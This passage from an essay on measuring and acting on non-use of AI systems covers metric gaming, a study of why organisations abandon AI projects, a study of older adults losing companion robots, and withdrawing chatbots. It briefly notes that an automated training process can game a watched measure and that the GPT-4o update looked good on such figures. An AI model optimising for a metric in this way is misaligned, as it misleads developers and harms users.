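Any measure people watch invites gaming, and keeping non-use out of training doesn't solve this problem. A product manager who has to explain every rise in abandonment can lengthen the inactivity threshold from 30 days to 90, send more reminder emails or hide the button for closing an account. But the manager has fewer ways to cheat than an automated training process that samples huge numbers of answers, and other people can see most of them.

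The people who measure non-use should not earn bonuses for reducing it, and the developer should count it as a success when users leave because they no longer need the system. The developer should interview users after a sudden fall in abandonment as well as after a rise, because the GPT-4o update looked good on this kind of figure. Testers should be able to stop a release even if the figures look good. After the update, OpenAI said it would block launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

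### Withdrawing a system

When repeated fixes fail, the remaining option is to withdraw the system. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations stop building or using AI systems. It draws on 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents, 85% of which ended after deployment, and a survey of practitioners about other cases.

Ethical concerns, mostly about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases. Practitioners described 17 projects, 12 that their organisations had dropped and five that they thought should have been. Technical and development problems played a part in 14 of the 17, lack of resources and organisational dynamics in nine each, and ethical concerns in only three. This difference is partly because an incident database contains harmful systems, while the practitioners mostly described projects that ended before release.

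Non-use can end a project. Low adoption in a pilot is among the reasons for stopping that Chappidi and Singh collected from earlier research. However, the reason an organisation announces may be incomplete. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford language model, had raised concerns about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned the cost of maintaining it. Few of the practitioners described any formal process for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI system.

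Low average use can also hide a few people who depend on the system. *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) reports on 13 older people in Japan, nearly all living alone at home, who had a small talking robot for one to four months before researchers took it back. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average loneliness rose from 1.8 on the day of its removal to 2.8 two months later. Relatives and care staff noticed no significant change.

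In interviews, nine of the 13 said they had felt lonely for a day to a week, and one said she had not felt lonely. The other three took a month or more to adjust, and one of them was still lonely after two months. Her caregiver said she had begun screaming and yelling more often, especially at night. None of the 13 regretted having had the robot, and one still opened her curtains on time each morning, a habit she had learned from using it.

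The true effect may have been larger, because the researchers left out three people who bought the same type of robot when theirs was due to be returned. They were probably among the most attached. The study also had no comparison group, so something else could have made people lonelier over those two months.

People can also miss a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues mention users who reported something like grief when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and some ChatGPT users told OpenAI that its safer 2025 model felt colder and that they had lost a friend. Complaints like these make it harder for a developer to withdraw a system that is harming some users.

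A developer can use the usage log to find the people who rely on a system most and contact them before shutting it down, giving them enough time to save their work and find a replacement. The developer should also record what would have to change before it offered the system again. Several practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey expected their organisations to revive abandoned projects, for example once staff had more time.
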